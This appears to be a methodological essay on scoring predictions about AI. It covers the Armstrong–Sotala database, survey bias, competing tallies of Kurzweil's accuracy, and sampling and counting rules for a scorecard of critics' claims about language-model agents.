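The groups now look different, although the samples are tiny. The figures for "others" match one and four people out of eight. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still clearly tended to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. But that range is about 1.5 times as wide as the original 16 to 25 years and contains about the same share of predictions, so the cluster is weaker than in the paper.

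AI Impacts considers a selection effect as one explanation for the differences between the groups. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to join the field, and those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to specialize in it. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though the data can't rule out that the AGI researchers knew something the others didn't. Optimistic groups distort the overall figure if they make more than their share of the predictions, as AI and AGI researchers did. A collection of "cannot" claims could have the opposite bias, because the people with a reason to write such claims are those who doubt that agents will work.

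### How 95 entries became 65

The spreadsheet had problems besides the expert column. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a revision that removed several kinds of entry.

AI Impacts first removed the summaries of large surveys. Armstrong had entered the median answer of a survey as one prediction, which AI Impacts thought was too different from a person's own public statement to belong in the same list. It also removed entries that seemed to repeat the same data from another source, and predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. The ten-year rule stops people who give many interviews from dominating the list, but still lets them count again after a decade. Other scorers might choose a different rule, especially for a field that changes as quickly as language-model agents.

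AI Impacts also removed entries that were not about general AI and entries from sources with a collection bias it couldn't correct. It gives the example of several predictions that AI was 70 years away, which came from people who were apparently asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later, or never. The database recorded only those who chose "within 70 years". If the question had been about 40 years, the same people would have produced a list of 40-year predictions. Similarly, a list of "cannot" claims taken from a debate about one task will name that task repeatedly, whatever else the speakers doubted.

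Finally, AI Impacts added some predictions it knew of and corrected small typing errors. Even with these additions, the list shrank from 95 entries to 65, so AI Impacts must have removed more than 30. The deleted entries are still on the last sheet of the new spreadsheet, most with a reason for the deletion.

The mean of Armstrong's median dates rose from 2040 to 2046, while their median stayed at 2030. AI Impacts warns that a few extreme dates strongly influence the means. For instance, Armstrong's own prediction of 2207 had raised the original mean by nearly two years, but a prediction of 2107 would have had the same effect on the median. The stable median is reassuring, but deleting a third of a list can still change a result. If 38 of a scorecard's 95 claims are refuted, the refuted share is 40%. Deleting 30 claims could lower it to 12%, if all 30 were refuted, or raise it to 58%, if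 none were. Readers can only tell whether the deletions affected the result if the scorer publishes the deleted claims.

### Two readings of one statement

AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single year with two. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year by which the statement implies that it is less likely than not. A prediction that AI will arrive in about 2045 gets 2045 for both. A prediction that AI won't arrive by 2080 gets a maximum improbable year of 2080 but no minimum probable year, because it doesn't imply when AI will arrive.

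This lets the database record both sides of a disagreement. In the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil, for example, 2029 is Kurzweil's minimum probable year and Kapor's maximum improbable year. Armstrong's method requires a date when the speaker expects AI, and Kapor never gave one.

On the revised list, the median is 2037 for the minimum probable year and 2033 for the maximum improbable year, both later than Armstrong's 2030. Under AI Impacts' reading, a statement that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minimum probable year of 3000, though the speaker probably expects AI much earlier. Armstrong's method can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the people who said them probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts and Armstrong both thought it useful to have independent readings of the same statements. A scorer of "cannot" claims could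 likewise judge each claim under a strict and a generous reading to see how much the result depends on the choice.

### Volunteered statements and surveys

AI Impacts compared each of seven sets of survey answers with statements from similar people in the database, and estimated from these comparisons that surveys give later dates than public statements.

| Survey | Median in comparable statements | Median in survey | Difference in years |
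|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| Klein | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI@50 | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

The surveys gave later dates than the statements in three cases and a slightly earlier date in one. The other three surveyed a mix of groups, and each median fell between the medians for those groups. AI Impacts summarizes the difference as on the order of a decade. The four rows with a single comparison figure average about ten years, but only five without Bainbridge. Most of Bainbridge's participants were neither AI researchers nor futurists, and the database has very few such people. Elsewhere on the same page, the median for such people since 2000 is 2101, not the 2062 used in the comparison. Measured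 against 2101, Bainbridge's survey would be 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later.

Two other details suggest that the difference could be larger than the table shows. AI@50 was a conference held at Dartmouth College in 2006, and its entry of 2056 is fifty years later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that participants were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and that 100 of the 123 answers were "more than 50 years" or "never". If the entry comes from that question, the true median is an unknown date after 2056. AI Impacts also points out that the surveys often asked for the year by which AI was as likely as not. People making statements may have given a later year than that, so the year by which they thought AI was as likely as not could be earlier than the database suggests.

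The comparison is also rough because AI Impacts counted the Kruel interviews, which are part survey and part public statement, in both groups. This would tend to make the groups look more alike. The table gives some evidence that people who volunteer predictions expect AI sooner than their colleagues do, but it can't support a precise correction, such as subtracting ten years from a survey result to estimate what public commentators think.

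### Michie's poll

The treatment of one old survey changes what the database seems to show about early AI researchers. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence took part in the survey in 1972, and the AI researcher Donald Michie reported it in 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little else is known about how the survey worked, or even whether Michie ran it. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post Armstrong wrote on Sotala's behalf, lists the answers. One expert expected human-level AI in 10 years, 16 in 20 years, 20 in 50 years, and 26 in more than 50 years.

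The original database appears to have counted the whole poll as one prediction. Under Armstrong's rule for collections of opinions, it would be a prediction of AI in 50 years, or 2022, because that was the median expert's answer. That entry would not show that 26 people expected it to take longer. This matters because the revised list has only six predictions from before 1980. All six put AI less than the typical 30 years away, so on their own they make early researchers look wildly optimistic. The poll covered about eleven times as many people, and most of them were not wildly optimistic.

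Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three-quarters of the poll's predictions had not yet been proven wrong. This was correct at the time, since 46 of the 63 answers were for 50 years or more. The 50-year answers came due in 2022, so the share not yet proven wrong is now 41%. Anyone citing the poll as evidence that early experts were sensible should therefore check the year of the count.

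Counting each answer separately would also be a problem, because the 63 answers would make up almost half of a combined list with AI Impacts' 65 entries, and one poll from 1972 would dominate any conclusions about experts. Removing the survey and comparing it with the statements, as AI Impacts did, is better than either way of combining them. Sotala took the poll as some support for the idea that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than the ones we hear from, but he called it a single data point.

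### People who don't answer

A survey can reach people who would never have volunteered a prediction, but they can still refuse to answer, and those who think the question is silly have the most reason to refuse.

Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire about human-level AI to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses, or 31%. The response rate was 65% among people invited from two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 49% among those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29% among the 100 most cited AI authors, and 10% among those from a Greek professional association. As a result, the AGI group made up 20% of those invited but 42% of respondents. Its median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, while the other groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. The overall median was also 2040, but it would probably have been later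 if every group had responded at the same rate.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had been criticizing AI research since the 1960s, was among those who declined. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he replied, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom saw that people who shared his view might be missing from their results. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three of the 28 then responded.

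The one extra philosopher's date for a 50% chance was 55 years later than that group's median but 9 years earlier than its mean. The two extra authors expected AI sooner than their group on both measures. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect AI later, but said the sample was too small to justify a confident judgment. We would give this result even less weight, because the other 25 people still hadn't answered. Someone who responds to a second, more personal request is unlikely to share Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire. Selecting people at random for the follow-up was a good idea, but it can reveal the bias only if most of them reply.

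The averages exclude some skeptics who did respond. The questionnaire let people tick "never" instead of giving a year, and 28 of them (16.5%) did so when asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 90% likely. The reported median of 2075 covers only the people who named a year. Armstrong's graph likewise omits early claims that AI was impossible.

### Five famous predictions

In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous statements in detail instead of coding many. They chose the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name, Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the field, a book by Kurzweil, and one philosophical argument each by John Searle and Steve Omohundro. They asked volunteers to score Kurzweil's predictions.

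Armstrong and colleagues asked how reliable each prediction should have looked at the time. The Dartmouth organizers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The organizers were leading experts and had broken the work into sensible parts, but they were badly wrong. They had already built simple models of a few human abilities, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that they assumed the rest would follow. Dreyfus had no background in AI and insulted AI researchers, but he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and gave good reasons, such as the ambiguity of human language. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an assessor in 1965 would have wrongly trusted the AI researchers over Dreyfus.

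A case study like this can explain why a prediction failed, which a list of 95 dates can't. It can also separate the good parts of a skeptic's argument from the bad. Dreyfus went on to claim that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run such machines would require something other than digital computers. Armstrong and colleagues thought he had taken a sound argument too far, since digital computers now beat every human at chess. Dreyfus later said he had never called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues judged him by what he wrote in 1965.

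Armstrong and Sotala were less strict about wording when a philosopher had made no testable prediction. John Lucas had argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognize the truth of a certain kind of statement about itself. They extracted a milder prediction from this argument, that self-reference will be a problem with advanced AI. They warned against using this method to strengthen or weaken an argument, but it is a reasonable way to learn something from Lucas. On a scorecard, however, it would replace a claim that one working machine could refute with a claim that is very hard to refute.

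We can't infer from the five cases how often experts or outsiders are right. An outsider who attacks a whole field is more likely to be remembered if he was partly correct, and a group of distinguished experts is more likely to be remembered if it was spectacularly wrong. Choosing famous examples could therefore produce a partly correct outsider like Dreyfus and a mistaken group of experts like the one at Dartmouth, even if experts were usually right and outsiders usually wrong. Armstrong and his coauthors warned that predictions by non-expert outsiders are most often in error. They also reported that all the predictors were overconfident. Even if the five had been chosen at random, the true share of overconfident predictors could be as low as 55%, by the usual 95% standard.

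### Few claims to score

The database can't supply a general success rate either. Only 15 of its 95 dated predictions had failed by 2012, and the others were still open. None could have been scored as correct, because human-level AI did not exist. A scorer who dropped the open predictions would have reported that 100% were wrong, while one who kept them would have reported 16%. Half of Armstrong's median dates fall in 2030 or earlier, so many more predictions are now due or soon will be. But nearly all of them are about when human-level AI will arrive, so a single event will settle most of them. Even scoring all 95 would provide little evidence of whether the same people can judge what AI will do on other tasks.

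The database is also a poor source of "cannot" claims. Most of the ones it has are probably among the 162 statements that gave no date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala said in 2012 that later papers would analyze the other types of prediction, but the 2014 paper discussed five famous examples instead of sampling from the 162. Someone could draw a random sample from them to learn how early arguments against AI turned out, but many of these statements would have no deadline, and none would be about language-model agents, which did not exist when Wang and Potter searched for predictions.

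## Searching for claims and drawing a random sample

The main problem with Wang and Potter's search is that nobody can repeat it. A scorer looking for claims about language-model agents can avoid this problem by recording the search. It also helps to choose the critics first and then look for their claims, because searching for claims directly mostly turns up ones that other people have already quoted.

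### Choosing critics, then collecting what they said

The rule for choosing critics must not depend on how their predictions turned out. A scorer could start with one list, such as everyone who wrote a paper about agents for a particular conference, answered a particular survey, or signed a particular open letter, and then keep those who made at least one "cannot" claim between 2023 and 2025. The scorecard then represents only the kind of critic on that list. For example, people who sign a letter against AI hype probably hold stronger views than people who tick "unlikely" on a survey.

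For each critic, the scorer then lists every newsletter, paper, social media account, talk and interview from the period. The scorer can look for pages that no longer exist by comparing the critic's current site with older copies in the Wayback Machine. Some critics may delete posts that turned out to be wrong, and a scorer who reads only what is still online will overrate those critics' accuracy.

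Luu took this approach in the 2022 review of futurists, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. Luu reviewed eight of them and explained why six others were left out. For example, Stephen Hawking's predictions were mostly too far in the future to grade, and John Zerzan seemed to be calling for change instead of predicting it. None of these reasons depended on whether the person's predictions had come true. But only three of the eight made enough checkable predictions for Luu to be willing to compare their accuracy rates, which were 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku.

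Luu read Kaku's book *Visions* from the beginning until somewhere in the middle, to avoid cherry-picking the worst passages, and didn't score statements that something "may" happen. Reading in order does prevent cherry-picking, but it left about half the book unread, and Kaku may have done better on the subjects he covered there. Choosing chapters at random would have taken about as much reading and represented the whole book.

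Everyone on Wikipedia's list had a poor record, so Luu added from memory some people who had done better. They included the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who reported winning all 23 of his bets. Luu warned that choosing them this way could introduce several biases. The comparison may help explain what good predictors do, but it can't show that programmers or economists predict better than futurists, because Luu picked these two for their accuracy.

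### A search that someone else can repeat

PRISMA 2020, a standard guideline for reporting systematic reviews in medicine, recommends that authors publish the full search strategy for every database and the date of each search. It also recommends a flow chart showing how many records they found and how many they dropped at each stage.

For claims about agents, the search string might be ("language model" OR "AI agent" OR LLM) AND (cannot OR can't OR "unable to" OR "will never"). The scorer runs it on every source on the list and logs the date, the source, the exact string and the number of results. The search will miss claims worded differently, such as "good luck getting one of these things to do your taxes". To estimate how often, the scorer can pick ten sources at random and read them in full. If they contain 50 claims and the search found 40 of them, it misses about one in five.

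In the invented example, suppose the searches return 6,000 results, of which 1,500 are duplicates. Of the remaining 4,500 pages, 3,200 contain no claim about agents and 100 can't be retrieved, which leaves 1,200 pages containing 1,560 claims. Readers who see these numbers in a flow chart can tell that the 100 lost pages might matter. They can also ask to see some of the 3,200 pages the scorer rejected, since a biased scorer could most easily remove inconvenient claims at that stage.

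### Estimating what the search missed

Two people who search separately can compare their results to estimate how many claims they both missed. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose the first searcher finds 1,200 claims and the second finds 900, of which 540 are also on the first list. The first searcher therefore found 60% of the second searcher's claims. If that searcher also found 60% of all claims, the total is 1,200 / 0.6 = 2,000. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

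1,200 × 900 / 540 = 2,000.

Together the searchers found 1,200 + 900 − 540 = 1,560 different claims, so they missed about 440 of an estimated 2,000. Chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain by about 80 either way.

The calculation assumes that the second searcher is as likely to find a claim the first missed as one the first found. Famous claims break this assumption because both searchers can find them easily. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 claims are famous, and each searcher has a 90% chance of finding each one. Each searcher then finds 360 famous claims, and both find 324 of the same ones. To reach the same totals as before, the first must find 840 of the 1,600 obscure claims and the second 540. If they search independently, both will find about 284 of the same obscure claims. The overlap is now 608 instead of 540, and the estimated total falls to about 1,780. The searchers would conclude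 that they had missed about 285 claims when they had missed more than 500.

Making a separate estimate for each group corrects the error in this example. For the famous claims, 360 × 360 / 324 gives 400, and the same calculation for the obscure ones gives 1,600. In practice, some claims within each group will also be easier to find than others, so the total will usually still be somewhat low. The estimate can also be too high if one person searches mainly newsletters and the other mainly podcasts, or if they fail to notice that two differently worded entries are the same claim. It also leaves out claims that neither searcher could have found, such as posts that the critic deleted before anyone archived them.

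Even if we know how many claims the search missed, we don't know how many of those were refuted. If 690 of the 1,560 claims found were refuted and only 110 of the 440 missed, a perfect random sample of the claims found would tend to show 44% refuted, while the share among all 2,000 is 40%. One warning sign would be a higher refuted share among the claims that both searchers found than among those that only one found. That would suggest that claims that are harder to find are less likely to be refuted, and the claims neither searcher found are presumably the hardest to find.

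### Drawing the sample

Checking all 2,000 claims would take a long time, so the scorer might number them and let a computer pick 200 at random. Every claim then has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If 40% of all claims were refuted, the sample will usually show between 34% and 46%. This margin comes from the standard formula for a 95% interval,

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N),

where p is the refuted share, n is the sample size and N is the number of claims in the population. The first two terms give 6.8 percentage points, and the last reduces this to 6.4 because the sample already contains a tenth of the population.

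A stratified sample can give a more precise estimate for the same amount of work. The scorer divides the claims into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. In the example, one critic made 500 claims, 80% of which were refuted, while the other 39 made 1,500, of which about 27% were refuted. A simple random sample might include too many of the prolific critic's claims. Drawing exactly 50 of that critic's claims and 150 of the others prevents this and reduces the margin of error to 5.7 points. A simple random sample would need about 250 claims to be as precise.

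Sometimes the scorer wants more claims from a small group than its size would justify, for instance to say something about the prolific critic individually. But drawing 100 claims from that critic and 100 from everyone else inflates the score to 53%, as in the earlier example of a famous critic. The remedy is to weight each claim by one divided by its inclusion probability:

| Group | Claims | Drawn | Inclusion probability | Weight | Refuted in sample | Weighted refuted |
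|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific critic | 500 | 100 | 1/5 | 5 | 80 | 400 |
| Other 39 critics | 1,500 | 100 | 1/15 | 15 | 27 | 405 |

Each of the prolific critic's sampled claims represents five claims in the population, and each of the others represents fifteen, so the weighted total is 805 refuted claims out of 2,000, or 40%. Weighting works only if the scorer knows each claim's probability of being sampled, so it can't correct a list compiled from memory.

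A third possibility is to choose claims in proportion to their audience. This makes sense if the scorer wants to know how often the claims people hear are wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 claims reached a million people each and 60 of those were refuted, while the other 1,900 reached 10,000 people each and 740 were refuted. The refuted share is 57% when weighted by audience, but 40% when every claim counts equally. The scorer should use the size of the audience when the critic made the claim, such as the number of newsletter subscribers that month. Later view counts are misleading because a claim can go viral after someone refutes it.

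Reviews of older technology forecasts suggest which strata might be useful. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they expected by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) asked eight experts to judge all 100 independently on a five-point scale. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, found the method reasonable enough that it saw little point in repeating the work. The experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct. Sampling only that part of the list would have greatly overstated Kahn and Wiener's overall accuracy.

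Other reviews also found that accuracy differs between kinds of forecast. Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) compared nine attributes of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only two, the forecasting method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They considered the overall accuracy quite high, but it differed greatly between technologies for handling information and those with physical effects. Claims about agents might be stratified by the type of task and by how long the critic thought it would remain impossible.

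### Several claims from each critic

The 40 critics in the example are the whole target population, but a scorer might want to draw conclusions about critics in general. Suppose the scorer picks 40 critics at random from several thousand, then picks five claims at random from each. The resulting 200 claims contain less information than 200 claims from 200 different critics, because a critic who was wrong about whether agents could book flights is more likely than average to have been wrong about spreadsheets too.

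If m is the number of claims per critic and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two claims by the same critic, the sample is worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent claims. With five claims per critic and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 1.8, so the 200 claims are worth about 111. The margin is then about 9 points instead of the 7 points for 200 independent claims from such a large population.

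Each additional claim from the same critic adds less information. Twenty claims from each of ten critics would also make 200, but they would provide only as much information as 42 independent claims. Even if the scorer read everything the 40 critics had written, it would provide no more information than 200 independent claims. We don't know the real correlation between claims about agents from the same critic. The original sample would be equivalent to 143 independent claims at a correlation of 0.1 and 77 at 0.4, so a scorer should estimate the correlation from the data before reporting a margin of error.

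The same people often appear repeatedly in real collections too. Grace found many such duplicates in the Armstrong–Sotala data. Claims by different people can also be related because they are about the same thing. When one agent learns to use a web browser reliably, fifty claims by thirty critics may prove false in a single week. A commenter on one assessment of Kurzweil gave the extreme example of someone making 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, which would almost certainly all be right or all be wrong.

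### Many scores for Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's record is a good test of how much a complete list can settle about a forecaster's accuracy, because several people have scored his predictions and their results range from 7% to 94%. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* includes predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) went through all 147 that he counted for 2009. He rated 86% correct, the figure Diamandis repeated, with another 17 predictions partially correct and 3 wrong. In an earlier assessment, which appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he had counted 108 predictions from the book and rated 102 of them, or 94%, entirely or essentially correct.

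Kurzweil accused some of his critics of selection bias. One had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and left out nearly all the rest. This is a fair complaint, and scoring all 147 predictions was the right response, but Kurzweil did the scoring himself.

Stuart Armstrong tried to get independent verdicts. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he describes first picking ten predictions at random and finding five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one unclassifiable. That sample is so small that the share of all the predictions that were true to some extent could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Armstrong then looked for volunteers to assess the complete set for 2009, which he had divided into 172 statements. According to a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people volunteered and nine took part. Each worked through the statements in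 a different random order. If they had all used the same order and stopped early, the later statements would have had hardly any ratings.

The nine volunteers made 531 assessments, about three per statement. They rated the statement true in 27% of assessments, weakly true in 15%, weakly false in 14% and false in 32%, and could not classify it in 11%. Armstrong and colleagues allowed some flexibility about dates by counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer assessed all 172 statements and so made almost a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point.

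A second group of volunteers, from a site called Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues considered this assessment less rigorous because it wasn't blinded or randomized. Years later, Armstrong organized an assessment of 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the ratings were true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

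| Judge | Predictions | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 30% |
| Later volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59, for various years | 7% |

The volunteers' figures in the table include "weakly true" ratings.

Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% cover the same predictions, because both were meant to include everything in the book about 2009. Armstrong divided the text into 25 more statements than Kurzweil did. As a rough check, suppose all 25 extra statements were false and everyone agreed with Kurzweil about the others. He would still have 127 right out of 172, or 74%. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the statements were judged.

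In the review of Zitron, Luu wrote that Kurzweil was 7% accurate on the exact predictions behind the 86% figure, but the list in Luu's 2022 review doesn't support this.

Luu scored the bulleted entries on the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited. Only 15 are for 2009, about 40 are for 2019, and the rest are for other dates. Most of the predictions behind the two figures are therefore different, so the verdicts alone can't explain the 79-point gap.

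Part of the difference comes from the predictions' dates. The first volunteers rated 42% of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true, and the later ones 24% of the 2019 predictions. With Luu's mix of the two years, those rates would give about 29%. Counting only the plain "true" ratings, as a strict judge might, would give about 16%. The remaining difference could come from Luu's stricter standards, from the choices of Wikipedia's editors, or from chance, since only four of the 59 predictions were right. Luu notes that the list leaves out Kurzweil's correct prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000. It also leaves out some wrong ones, such as his prediction that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019.

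Where the lists do overlap, the judges disagree about what the predictions meant. One prediction was that people would use personal computers small enough to wear as jewelry or carry in a pocket. Kurzweil counted a version of it as correct because people kept phones in their pockets and pinned iPod nanos to their blouses. Luu marked the Wikipedia version wrong because it listed computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and was right only about the book-sized ones. They also disagreed about displays in eyeglasses. Kurzweil pointed out that companies were selling them and the US Army was using them, and that he had never said they would be common. Luu replied, in effect, that limited use couldn't count as a success, since pilots already had head-mounted displays when Kurzweil made the prediction.

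People who accept the same ratings can still get different scores from them. Luu objected to the figure of 12% true for 2019, which pools all the volunteers' ratings, because volunteers had skipped statements as they liked and so some statements counted more than others. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, and found that only 3 of the 105 averages (3%) rounded to "true". But averaging also reduced the share of clear failures. Although 52% of the individual ratings were "false", only 32 statements (30%) had an average of at least 4.5. When volunteers disagree about a statement, its average moves towards the middle of the scale, so the 3% measures how often they agreed that Kurzweil was right.

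## Deciding what counts as one claim

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his book, and Armstrong divided the same text into 172 statements. Books and newsletters aren't divided into claims, so a scorer has to decide where each claim begins and ends and which sentences to leave out. These decisions can change the score as much as the choice of critics.

Suppose a critic published this paragraph in January 2024:

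> Today's agents can't book a flight without help. By the end of 2025 they still won't be able to book a flight, file a tax return or run an online shop, and unless someone invents a better kind of memory, they won't finish a week-long project by then either. The companies will either fix this or keep promising to. I'll repeat what I said last spring: no agent will file a tax return by the end of 2025.

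A scorer who keeps each forecast as the critic phrased it gets two claims, one about the three tasks and one about the week-long project. Counting each task separately gives four. Counting every statement adds the remark about the present, the sentence about the companies and the repeated forecast, for a total of seven.

Suppose that by the end of 2025 agents could book flights, but nobody had shown one filing a tax return, running a shop or finishing a week-long project. Suppose also that nobody had invented the better memory and the companies were still making promises.

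| Rule | Claims | Refuted | Refuted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep each forecast as phrased | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Count each task separately | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Count every statement | 7 | 1 | 14% |

Under the first rule, the forecast about the three tasks is refuted as soon as agents can do one of them. Repeating a forecast can also change the share of claims refuted. If agents had learned to file tax returns instead of booking flights, the last row would show two refuted claims out of seven, or 29%, because the critic made the tax return forecast twice.

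We would usually count each task as a separate claim in a scorecard about what agents can do, since readers want to know which tasks the critics were wrong about. But this gives a critic who lists ten tasks in one sentence ten times the weight of a critic who names one. A scorer can record which sentence each claim came from and calculate the score both by task and by sentence.

### Splitting sentences and keeping conditions

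A scorer can split a sentence if the speaker is committed to each part. "Agents won't book flights or file tax returns" contains two claims, because an agent doing either one would prove the speaker wrong. "No agent will do both in one session" is a single claim, because an agent that did only one of them wouldn't contradict it.

An either-or forecast also has to count as one claim. Zitron forecast that OpenAI would collapse or raise a lot more money, but the Reddit list left out the second half. Suppose a forecaster thinks a collapse has a 20% chance and new funding a 79% chance. That forecaster would give the full forecast a 99% chance of coming true, but the half on the list only 20%.

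The claim should also include its conditions. If someone invents the better memory and an agent then finishes a week-long project, the critic in our example has neither succeeded nor failed, so we would mark the claim void and leave it out of the denominator. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so scoring claims that way would reward critics for adding conditions that are never met.

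Real sentences are often harder to divide into claims than invented ones. In a 2024 passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter simianwords, Zitron wrote that generative AI could only get better "in a linear fashion", and that he saw no signs that the transformer, the design behind most language models, could do significantly more than it already did. The second part is literally only about what Zitron had noticed, so no later model could refute it. The commenter reads it as a forecast and points out that Zitron wrote it before reasoning models came out. Most readers probably took it as a forecast too, but the scorer should mark such a claim as an interpretation.

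Luu also had to turn rhetoric into forecasts. Zitron called Google's target of 500 million Gemini users so unrealistic that someone should have been fired over it. Luu took this to mean that Google would miss the target, and Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron also wrote that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no realistic buyer. Luu took this to imply that Cursor would not sell even for $10 billion, and it sold for $60 billion. Both readings are reasonable, but Luu inferred the $10 billion figure. The scorecard should give the original quotation, its date and a link next to the scorer's version of the claim. This also helps if people later deny that the speaker said it. Luu says Zitron's defenders often deny that he repeatedly said language models could not improve further.

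### Forecasts and descriptions of the present

"Agents can't book a flight today" describes the present, just as Marcus and Davis's lists of GPT-3 failures described that model, so a later model's success wouldn't make it false. Zitron makes many such statements. In December 2024 he said that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu thought both statements were plainly false when Zitron made them, but didn't list them because they weren't predictions.

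Luu considered combining a critic's statements that nothing changed in 2024 and that nothing changed in 2025. Together, they imply that AI had the same capabilities in January 2026 as in December 2023. But Luu acknowledged that people say "no change" when they mean "very little change", and small changes can add up. A scorer should therefore avoid scoring a claim that follows only from combining several of a critic's statements.

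Some descriptions contain a forecast. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies no longer knew how to grow, naming Google and Microsoft. Luu replied that between 2023 and 2025, Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion to $201 billion, Alphabet's from $307 billion to $403 billion, and Microsoft's from $228 billion to $305 billion. Luu thought it would go against the spirit of the statement to argue that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. Luu treated the talk's argument about the three companies as one prediction, whereas a scorer who counted each company separately would have recorded at least three failures.

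### Repeats and claims not worth scoring

Some people repeat the same claim every week, so we need a rule for counting repeats. AI Impacts merged predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart, but a decade is too long for claims about agents. We would merge claims by the same speaker about the same task with the same deadline, and keep the date of the earliest one. If the speaker later changes the deadline, we would count that as a new claim, because the speaker has had a chance to look at the evidence again.

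Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 predictions by 30 people, including six by Elon Musk. Some predictions overlap with earlier ones or revise them. Musk accounts for 14% of the list if every statement counts, but only 3% if each person counts once. The list includes only failed predictions, so it can't be used to measure how often anyone is right.

We can't judge a forecaster by predictions that were almost certain to come true, such as "The companies will either fix this or keep promising to." Luu removed predictions like this from the Zitron review and used the Brier score to justify the decision. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A correct prediction made with 99.9% confidence scores 0.000001, and a wrong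 one scores 0.998. Someone who makes ten wrong predictions at that confidence therefore averages 0.998. If they add 990 tautologies at the same confidence, their average falls to about 0.01, even though the original ten predictions are still wrong.

However, removing safe claims can change a score a lot. If 80 of 200 claims are refuted and the scorer removes 40 of the other 120 as too obvious, the refuted share rises from 40% to 50%. The scorer needs a rule for "too obvious" based only on what people knew when the critic made the claim. The same rule must apply to optimists, so that it also excludes safe predictions such as "computers will be faster next year."

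Claims that nobody could check also have to be excluded, and the verdicts on the rest should not favor the speaker. In *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, Miessler had an AI system grade his record. The first version used ten categories, and readers noticed that seven of them were different ways of being right. The revised version has five, including one for opinions that can't be graded. Those opinions don't count towards the total, and open predictions get no credit.

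### Checking the rules with two readers

Two people can test whether the rules are clear by applying them to the same text without seeing each other's answers. Ideally, neither knows how the claims turned out. A coder who knows that agents can now book flights might, perhaps without noticing, split a critic's list to make the critic look better or keep it whole to make the critic look worse.

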